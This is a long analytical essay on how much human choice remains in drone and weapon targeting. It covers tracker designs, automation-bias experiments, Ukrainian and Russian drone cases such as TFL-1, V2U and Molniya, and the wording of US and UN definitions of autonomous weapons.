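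A third design draws a box around every runner it detects and lets the parent choose one. Some Ukrainian attack drones have such a display, according to benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, citing the German newspaper Bild. The display draws green boxes around possible targets and purple boxes around those the system has already recognised. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red. An analyst told Bild that Ukraine was not using fully automatic strikes at that stage because the front was so chaotic that they might hit friendly equipment.

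An operator with such a display still compares candidates and prefers one, which is what Sari means by selecting. But the detector has produced the list, and the operator may not have time to check each entry. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot whose drone rapidly supplies a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged as a threat. The pilot might overlook the mistake in the rush.

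A yes-or-no prompt goes further. The camera shows the parent one runner, and the parent chooses whether the camera should follow her. War on the Rocks (2026) describes the military equivalent as a "triage trap". A commander who sees several plausible targets can give too much weight to the machine's top-ranked one, but can still see the others. If the software shows only its "best" target, the commander can decide whether that target is acceptable, but not whether it is better than the others.

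The prompt can still be a good safeguard. A person with a clear picture and enough time can notice that the "howitzer" is a tractor and refuse. The person could also refuse candidates until the right one appears, but only if there is time and the software keeps offering more.

With a lapsing veto, the camera announces which runner it is about to follow and starts after ten seconds unless the parent presses "stop". She decides only whether to interrupt. If she does nothing, she may agree, or she may not have checked the camera's choice in time. A drone operator may also have lost the radio link. Jamming that cuts the link before the operator answers prevents the attack under a yes-or-no prompt, but under a lapsing veto it removes the operator's only way to stop the attack.

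When the tracker gets no prompt, the person makes all their decisions before tracking starts. The parent chooses where to point the camera, when to turn it on and perhaps which class of object it should look for. The crew of a Harpy are in much the same position.

This order shows how much of the choice is left to the person, not how carefully the person makes it. An operator who clicks freely on a blurred shape with two seconds left may take less care than one who studies a single candidate for a minute before approving it.

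### Small changes that move a system along the scale

Four changes can move a product from one of these designs to another. Most are small if a detector is already on board:

| Change | What someone alters | How large the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Seed source | Whether the tracker's box comes from a click or from the detector | Small with a detector on board; otherwise a developer must train one and may need a faster processor |
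| Default when nobody answers | Whether silence counts as "no" or "yes", and after how long | A setting, if the product already has a timer |
| Rule for re-acquisition | Whether the software asks the person after a loss, looks for the same object or accepts any object of the class | A modest change to the program |
| Class filter | Which classes the detector may offer | A setting for classes it has learned; new training for any others |

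The default, which is what the system does if the operator doesn't respond, has a large effect even though it looks minor. With the same screen, detector and tracker, changing the default can turn a yes-or-no prompt into a limited time to object, after which the system proceeds.

The re-acquisition rule is easy to overlook because it matters only after the tracker loses its target. *ClickBAIT-v2* (2018) describes software that used a tracker to help train a detector. The user clicked on an object to start the tracker and had to click again if the tracker failed, so a person made the choice every time. A camera could instead search for the runner it lost, at the risk of confusing her with someone else, as all such trackers can. Or it could go back to the detector and follow whichever runner now scores highest. The camera may then follow a girl nobody chose for the rest of the race, even though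 the parent marked her daughter by hand and a log would contain a real click.

The effect of a class filter depends heavily on the rest of the design. If a person can click anywhere, the filter hardly matters. If clicks snap to detections, it determines what the person can mark. If there is no prompt, choosing the filter is most of what the person decides about the target.

The filter and the confidence threshold can also change the design without anyone intending it. If a stricter setting leaves only one box on a screen that used to show six, the operator who was choosing among candidates now faces a yes-or-no prompt. This also happens, with no change of settings, when only one object in view scores high enough. A product's place on the scale may therefore change during use.

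An organisation can have the same effect by changing its instructions to operators. Two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in 2003. An automated aid had made an error, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that established practice also favoured the automated settings. If an army tells its crews to approve whatever the software proposes, the prompt becomes a formality even though the code hasn't changed.

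### Does the person who confirms really decide?

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. If the bias is strong enough, people will approve whatever appears in a yes-or-no prompt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject advice they should have trusted.

In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, all partly hidden. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, either well tested or still in testing. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing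 it.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 19 percent for people least familiar with AI, 29 percent for those with moderate familiarity, and 22 percent for the most familiar. People who know a little about AI may overrate it. But the figures include changes that corrected a mistake, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did.

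In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following it, and civilians 18 percent.

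The cadets' training may explain the difference, which remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The surveys were also three years apart, and people had seen a lot more of AI by the second.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials behind it roughly matches the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who agreed with the machine because they had the right answer from the start and kept it.

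Other experiments found much more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its mark. Participants had to recall whether it contained enemies or civilians, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

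In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58 percent of cases where the robot's differed from theirs, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, the 423 participants did so in 67 percent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Participants still changed their identification 65 percent of the time when a plain machine displayed a different one in a text box.

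These results probably differ from the cadets' mainly because participants in the study by Holbrook and colleagues had only a shaky memory to check the robot's assessment against. The picture was still on the screen, but the mark was gone. The researchers point out that the task does not resemble real military procedure, but an operator looking at a few grey pixels through a poor video link may be in a similar position.

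Expertise matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, and those of the nine that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias.

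Soldiers may even be too suspicious of targeting software. *Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), who co-wrote the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. It also compares trust in two sources, and people who trust software less than an officer can still approve too many of the software's mistakes.

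Labels on a video may have less influence than a direct recommendation. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed Australian cadets short clips of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The cadets could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. Some clips had a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on 54 cadets who saw clear video or on 27 others who saw a blurred version. The object had a much larger effect. In one set of clear clips, replacing a rifle with an oddly shaped camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94 to 32 percent.

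With so few cadets, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The clips lasted about 20 seconds, which some cadets found slow. Many cadets stopped trusting the labels after the first obvious mistake. A better detector would make fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining ones might be harder to catch.

The experiment closest to a real yes-or-no prompt is a US Navy study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025). It tested 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on sonar images of the sea floor. Software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each one. Over a day and night without sleep, they accepted 21 to 27 percent of the wrong cues and rejected 17 to 22 percent of the right ones.

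Those rates give a rough idea of what a reviewer adds. In the earlier howitzer example, a recognizer at its middle threshold reported an average of 9.5 howitzers and 9.9 other objects. A reviewer who performed like the rested sonar operators would approve about 7.4 of the howitzers and 2.7 of the other objects. Such a reviewer is clearly doing more than rubber-stamping, but about a quarter of the approved strikes would still hit the wrong thing, down from half without review, and about two howitzers would be missed. These rates come from sonar images rather than drone video, so the real figures could be quite different.

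These experiments mostly test whether people notice when a machine misclassifies something. They provide little evidence about whether people would have chosen the same target from a fuller list. A person could reject every tractor and still approve whichever howitzers the software showed first. Participants were also asked for an answer, so the results are weak evidence of how people would use a veto that expires while they are busy elsewhere.

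### When the machine is right and the person is wrong

People who favour machine proposals reply that unaided humans also choose badly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. If they had trusted the system, they would not have shot down the airliner.

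A simple formula shows when advice helps. Suppose an object is either a target or not, and a person who works alone is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*. When they disagree, the person gives way in a share *r* of cases, regardless of who is right. Then:

accuracy after advice = *h* + *r* · (*m* − *h*)

If the person is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent, deferring to the machine in half of the disagreements raises the person's accuracy to 87.5 percent. If the machine's answers are random, as they were with Holbrook and colleagues' robot, accuracy falls to 65 percent. A person who defers more often when wrong than when right does better than the formula predicts, which is why a clear picture and good training help.

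Experiments give the reply mixed support. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that automated aids helped people sort shapes when the task was difficult. But in Smith and colleagues' study, rested sonar operators found 79 percent of the targets with or without the software's circles. Their success rate held steady through the night with the circles, but nobody tested them without the circles when they were tired, so the software may not be the reason.

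Even where machine advice reduces errors, it does not have to supply the tracker's starting box. The operator could click first, and the detector could then check the click and warn that the "lorry" looks like a bus. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request.

The drawback is that a person has to find each target before the machine can provide information about it, which is slow. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference at headquarters level with a hypothetical human-led process that identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. An army that bought the software for that speed would have little interest in a design that requires a person to click first.

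## From camera drones to strike drones that follow a marked target

Hobby drones began to follow people in about 2014, at first without using their cameras. The IRIS+, from the American company 3D Robotics, flew toward the satellite position reported by its owner's phone. The AirDog, marketed to surfers and snowboarders, followed a tag on the owner's wrist. Whoever carried the phone or tag had designated herself as the target, so the drone could not follow another surfer by mistake. But satellite positions can be several metres off, so the camera sometimes pointed at empty water instead of the surfer.

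A drone can follow a tag only if the target agrees to carry a transmitter, which an enemy tank crew will not do, so this method was of little use in weapons. Following by sight does not require the target's cooperation.

### What the owner of a camera drone marks

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the camera drone market, introduced a visual following feature called ActiveTrack on its Phantom 4 in March 2016. The owner taps a person on the phone's screen or drags a box around her and then confirms, and the drone follows her.

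Later models also mark possible subjects automatically. The Mavic 2 of 2018 could recognise and mark up to 16 people, vehicles and other subjects at once. The owner could either tap one of these or drag a box around something the software had not marked. DJI's small Neo, on sale since 2024, can be used without a screen. It can take off from the owner's palm and start filming whoever is in front of it, so she selects herself by standing there.

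DJI warns in its manuals that the drone may switch from one subject to another when the two pass close together. When the drone loses the subject for good, it generally stops following and hovers until the owner marks someone again. This would not work for a strike drone that is diving at a lorry and has lost its radio link, because its operator could not mark the target again.

Skydio, an American company, launched a drone in 2018 that could follow a person through trees without crashing. Its app highlighted people for the owner to tap. For a later model, the company sold a separate beacon that reported the owner's satellite position. The drone followed her by camera and used the beacon to find her again when the camera lost her. The beacon suits re-acquisition well because only the right person carries it.

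Skydio stopped selling to consumers in 2023 to concentrate on businesses, police forces and armies. Ukraine's defence ministry has connected Skydio's drones to Delta, the military's shared digital map, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk also moved from consumer products to military drones. He started Petcube, which sold a million cameras that let owners watch their pets and throw them treats, and now runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law.

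### Marking a target before the link fails

Most strike drones in Ukraine are small quadcopters. The pilot flies them by watching video from a camera in the nose, which is why soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. The video often fails in the last few hundred metres because a jammer protects the target or the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill.

The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the usual remedy for a lost video link. While the video still works, the pilot picks any object on the screen, such as a bunker or a soldier, and the drone keeps flying toward it after the link fails. The newspaper compares this to the focus tracking that ordinary cameras have had for years. In missile terms, it is lock-on after launch with a person watching the video, which Spike gunners have had for decades. The main novelty is the price, since The Fourth Law's module costs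 between $50 and $100.

A drone's ability to follow a target its pilot has marked goes by many names. The Kyiv Independent calls it last-mile targeting, manufacturers tend to call it terminal guidance, some analysts call it machine vision, and CSIS counts it under autonomous navigation. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy and that its forces often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned. A claim that a brigade flies autonomous drones may therefore mean only that its pilots can click on a target and let the drone steer itself the rest of the way.

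Combat video does little to show whether the pilot or the drone chose the target. The Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko wrote of one early video, in which an FPV drone hits a tank despite jamming, that the drone had done the last part of its job by itself. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* called such claims "a bit overblown". The drone might have followed an object that the pilot had locked onto, but an autopilot that held the last course would also have hit a parked tank. The video would have looked the same if the drone had chosen the tank itself.

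Early trackers were also unreliable. Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in 2023. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble with moving targets.

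Both armies turned instead to drones controlled through an optical fibre that unreels in flight, so jammers cannot block the signal. The pilot steers them all the way to impact, so this was a return to manual guidance. Drones with trackers remained rare for some time. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

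### TFL-1

The Fourth Law's module, TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres of the flight. Drawing on reporting by Le Monde, Velhan wrote in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that around 20 brigades were using it. By October 2026, dozens of units were flying the company's own drone with the module built in, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

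An NPR reporter watched a test in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone with a control stick and selected a battered car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Because the car was moving, the test rules out an autopilot that only holds its last course. But the company arranged the demonstration, and only one car was on the road, so the test could not show what the drone would do if two similar cars crossed paths.

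The company's head of testing told NPR that humans select the target. Azhnyuk described the underlying technology more broadly, saying it can navigate, choose a target or fly toward one without a human. The two statements are compatible because, as with Anduril's Altius, the equipment may be able to do more than the company allows.

Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that simpler trackers lock onto a set of pixels and lose the target when it drives through a shadow or behind trees, whereas his module recognises it again. The module uses a neural network trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and aircraft. The network helps the drone stay with the vehicle the pilot marked, but it also means that each drone already carries software that could select targets in place of the pilot.

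The names of the module's settings don't make it clear whether the pilot or the software selects the target. Velhan lists a green mode for "manual tracking", a red one for "AI targeting" and a blue one that uses a stronger neural network against armour. NPR's reporter saw the red flash after the pilot had selected the car, so the red mode probably follows a target that a person has marked, even though "AI targeting" sounds as if the machine chooses.

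### How often these drones hit

Several hit rates are in circulation, and nearly all of them come from people who make or use the product:

| Reported result | Basis | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hits from 10 | First launches with TFL-1 by one front-line unit | Test data, via Le Monde and Velhan |
| About half | First 20 strikes with TFL-1 by the Nemesis brigade | A pilot in the brigade, via Le Monde and Velhan |
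| From 20% to 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade, number of flights not given | Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent |
| From 10–20% to 70–80% | Drones with "autonomous navigation" in general | Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, in interviews with CSIS |

A drone that hits 80 percent of the time would hit ten times in a row in about one series out of nine, so ten straight hits are not conclusive. About ten hits in 20 strikes is consistent with a true hit rate of roughly 30 to 70 percent. The difference between the two series is too large to be likely by chance alone, so the conditions probably differed. The Nemesis figure describes strikes in combat, and an engineer quoted in the same article said reliable performance was "extremely difficult", especially against soldiers on foot.

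The last two rows agree closely, but they may not be independent, because CSIS spoke to Ukrainian manufacturers, who are a fairly small group. The rows also lack the details needed to compare them. A brigade that gets new equipment may also get new training and better pilots. And CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a near miss could count as a success.

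Still, the direction is plausible, because a mediocre tracker can do little harm to a drone that would otherwise fall when its link fails, and brigades keep ordering the modules. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, but buyers can at least see whether their drones reach their targets.

The most important number for the rule that a person selects and a machine tracks is how often a drone hits a different object from the one the pilot marked. These figures show only how often a drone hit something worth hitting. An army has little reason to count the mismatches, because if a pilot marks one enemy lorry and the drone destroys the next one in the column, the brigade will log a success.

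Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and showed the reporter pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each. These percentages are confidence scores, which are easy to mistake for a measure of how often the software is right.

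### When the software sees the target first

In interceptor drones, which chase other drones, the machine has a bigger role. Ukraine uses them against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, describes the system on the LITAVR, an interceptor made by F-Drones. The system highlights a target at up to two kilometres, depending on the weather. The operator confirms by eye that it is the right one and presses "Intercept", and the drone flies to it. The pilot can still control the thrust and set off the charge. F-Drones has fitted the system to every LITAVR it has built since March 2026.

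This is a yes-or-no prompt, and how much the operator's confirmation adds depends on how much the operator can see. Martyshchenko and Kuzakov's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator needed"), from the Ukrainian service of Radio Liberty, quotes an enthusiast for AI-equipped drones who says that the operator may not see the target at all, even though the AI has detected it from a kilometre away and drawn a box around it. At that distance, the operator may have to trust the box or wait until the drone is closer.

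Accounts conflict on how well the software recognises targets. CSIS's interviewees said recognition worked at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the manufacturer who called the technology "raw" in May 2025 also said the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, the AI regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. Some of this disagreement must be due to the cameras, which range from cheap analogue ones to the expensive sensors on large reconnaissance drones. The targets differ too, and a Shahed against an empty sky is much easier to find than a tank under a tree.

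Mistakes are also less dangerous in the air. An interceptor that goes after the wrong object will usually be wasted on another drone, although hitting a crewed aircraft would be much worse. On the ground, Bondar told the Kyiv Independent, software trained on the footage Ukraine has collected can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The pilot has to make that judgement when the software draws a box around a person.

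### A picture as the mark

A person can also designate a target for a drone that has never had it on camera. In a test that the Kyiv Independent attended, a large reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle. The operators passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which set off to find the car using its own camera. Rain blurred the lens and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered and reached the car without anyone touching the controls.

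Here people chose an individual object, and the machine had to recognise it later from another viewpoint. This lets people select a target from farther away than with the pilot's click, at a range of a hundred kilometres or more. The selection is also less reliable than the click, because the pictures would match any other car of the same model and colour, and the original may have driven away in the meantime.

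Operation Spiderweb comes fairly close to this test. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with 117 FPV drones it had smuggled into Russia and launched from the roofs of cabins on lorries. Pilots controlled the drones through mobile phone networks and could see their targets on video. A few days later, the SBU said that some drones had lost the signal and switched to AI, which flew them along a planned route to a designated target.

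On that account, people had selected the targets, which were large bombers parked in the open where satellites could photograph them beforehand. Most of the drones also had a pilot. This puts Spiderweb closer to marked-target drones than to weapons that select their own targets. But press reports also said developers had trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. Software that recognises a type of bomber can find the one the planners chose or the one parked next to it equally well. The planners may not have cared which of a row of similar aircraft a drone hit after losing its signal.

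Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that after Spiderweb, Russia altered the look of its aircraft with paint and tyres to confuse drones that compare their camera view with a stored image. These precautions are evidence of what Russia feared, though they are sometimes taken as a clue to how the drones worked. Satellite images had already shown tyres on Russian bombers as early as 2023.

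### The Kargu-2 and a test near Bakhmut

The Kargu-2 in Libya is still the best-known case of a drone that supposedly chose its own victims, but the evidence is thin. The UN panel that raised the case in 2021 wrote that the drones had been programmed for a "fire, forget and find" capability, which describes how they were set up rather than how they were used. The panel gave no details of a specific attack in which a Kargu-2 found its own target, and did not say that one had killed anybody in that mode. It also wrote that drones had "remotely engaged" the retreating fighters, a phrase that fits control by a pilot at least as well as autonomous targeting.

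STM, the manufacturer, maintains that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. STM also contributed to the confusion by advertising the drone's onboard image processing and machine learning. A recording of the control link or the drone's mission log might settle the matter, but neither is public.

Another claim comes from the side that launched the drones. In the New Scientist article *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a Ukrainian test in 2024. He said ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator, set to attack whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. According to Kokhanovskyy, piloted drones sent to inspect the area afterwards showed that the attack had hit two or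 so soldiers and a lorry.

People had chosen the area and the drones chose what to attack within it, so if the account is accurate, the machines clearly selected the targets. But the account comes from one man. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes him as a supplier of the technology, speaking at a press event two years later. He said the drones sent back no video, so nobody watched them choose, and the inspectors had to infer from the damage what ten drones had done in a busy part of the front.

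### V2U

Russia has used the V2U, a small winged drone, in Ukraine since about February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence, which has examined captured V2Us, says their key feature is the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has also inspected the wrecks, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day.

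That month, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. He said they circled above it, apparently detected some vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, and dived on them. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) offers two possible explanations. If the drones did choose their own targets, the software may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, or its developers may have trained it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them.

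A third possibility is that a person picked the market, since the V2U also carries a mobile phone connection through which an operator can fly it by video. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* stresses this, and adds that it was unclear what the drones had learned to attack. Its author thought the software could easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, but that a civilian car carrying soldiers would be very hard to pick out unless the drone saw them get in.

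Judging by its hardware, a V2U could plausibly find targets by itself, but this does not show that one did so on a given day. An operator could have chosen the target over the drone's phone connection, just as one could have over the Kargu-2's control link.

### Molniya, July 2026

Better evidence came from a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, one of them a 19-year-old student. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officials and drone experts told The New York Times, which investigated the strike. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Molniyas from these attacks had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are sold for robots and other civilian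 uses.

The missing antennas mean that no pilot could have steered these drones or marked a target on their video, which remains possible for the V2U. This alone does not prove that the drones selected anything, since a cruise missile can also fly without further contact to a building that a planner chose. The software is stronger evidence. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain for navigation and could tell from the code which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

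Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Meduza both call the drone fully autonomous, but the account Meduza relays gives people a larger role than that suggests. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and near the end of the flight it looks for something it has been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. In this case, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a building beside the station and exploded there.

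If the operator had selected that station and the software only looked for the tanks on its forecourt, the software was choosing an aim point, much as a Javelin picks where on a tank to strike. If it would have attacked any propane tank it saw on the way, it was selecting targets by class, like a Harpy. The two designs can share a camera, a computer and a trained detector, and differ only in where the program lets the drone search. The people who read the code may know which design was used, but the published accounts don't show which one was used. Either way, the people who sent the drone to a petrol station in a city made the decision that put civilians at risk.

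The evidence also has gaps. It comes from one side in the war, though reporters photographed the computers in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were its products. Neither wreck came from the drone that killed the three people. Even so, the case is much better documented than the Kargu-2 case or the test near Bakhmut, and Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

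It also makes some earlier assessments outdated. Before the strike, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts had told Euromaidan Press that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. One developer, however, said both sides already had the capability but rarely used it, which turned out to be closer to the truth than the article's headline.

### One step apart

Ukraine is moving the same way. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were using occupied Crimea to test systems that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August.

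It is unclear whether Ukraine's own rules allow this. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published that August, states that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. It also states that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the requirement is an internal instruction that the ministry can waive for a test. Tom's Hardware describes the prohibition more narrowly, as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage, and reports that officials were already discussing with companies how to loosen it.

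*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian study published in November 2026 by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, describes how little these systems differ technically. Cheap onboard computers can keep a drone on an object that an operator has chosen. Somewhat better ones, still civilian products, can find and classify targets and offer them to the operator for approval. The study argues that a weapon that needs no operator is only one step further, and that existing hardware and software already make that step possible.

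The study also explains why an army would take that step despite the errors. Without a link, a long-range drone can attack only targets whose positions are known in advance. A drone that recognises its own targets can attack vehicles that have moved since the last satellite picture. If a quarter of its choices are wrong, an army can compensate by launching more drones, according to the study. That reasoning counts a wrong choice as a wasted drone and leaves out the harm to people nearby.

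## How official definitions word the line

Whether that last step puts a drone into a stricter legal category depends on which text applies. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, paragraph 25 of the UN expert group's report and a bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2026 are all meant to separate weapons that choose targets from weapons that follow a person's choice. They share most of their vocabulary, but differences in small words such as "can", "and" and "or" affect how they treat even a Javelin.

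### "Can" and "is intended to"

The 2023 directive, as Sari quotes it, calls a weapon system autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" after activation without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

A weapon can meet both definitions, because "can" describes what it is able to do and "is intended to" describes what people plan for it. For example, a drone's software might be able to find and attack a howitzer unaided, even though its crew always choose the howitzer themselves. The drone is autonomous because it can select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous because its makers and crew intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive requires senior review for weapons with both kinds of mode, which covers drones with a separate autonomous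 mode. This requirement helps less when the software has the ability but no separate mode for it.

Just Security avoids the overlap by calling a weapon autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets by itself, though the word "authorized" does not appear in the official definition. This reading is sensible, and it fits the view of the Congressional Research Service (2024) that the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role. But it means that a new order can change a weapon's category without any change to the weapon itself.

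The 2012 version of the directive also covered lost communications. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the link failed or degraded, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. If a pilot had marked a lorry before jamming began, the drone could still hit it. But it could not attack a target still awaiting the pilot's decision merely because no veto arrived, which would be most dangerous when the pilot might be unable to send one.

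This rule is stricter than the definition in one respect, because it applies to the design rather than to anyone's intentions. It is less clear about re-acquisition. If a drone loses the marked lorry and resumes on another, it has engaged something nobody selected, but its designers could call that a tracking error.

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security argued for tightening the existing definitions instead of replacing them. It called on the Pentagon to explain how they apply to current weapons and to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. It also noted that some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. To end that situation, officials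 would have to use either "can" or "is intended to" in both definitions, and each option has a drawback. Using "can" would mean senior review for many weapons that crews now use under close control, while using "is intended to" would give great weight to a manufacturer's statement of purpose.

### How "identify" left the UN draft and came back

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and decides by consensus. Since the talks began, its members have argued over which verbs to use. Sari traces the argument to 2014, when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed focusing on a weapon's "critical functions", which it listed as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

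A year later, the ICRC defined "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. By that definition, a machine that tracks is doing part of the selecting, so the rule that a person selects and a machine tracks nearly contradicts itself. Switzerland adopted the ICRC's wording. In 2018, the United Kingdom instead separated detecting a target from selecting it. In its view, even Phalanx, the usual example of an autonomous weapon, only detects targets by parameters that its controller has set, and does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning.

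The group's first agreed wording came in 2019, and its drafts then changed several times:

| Date | Verbs in the text |
|---|---|
| 2019 | autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target", or support those tasks |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage a target" |
| May 2025 | "select and engage a target" |
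| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" |
| September 2026 (adopted) | "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |

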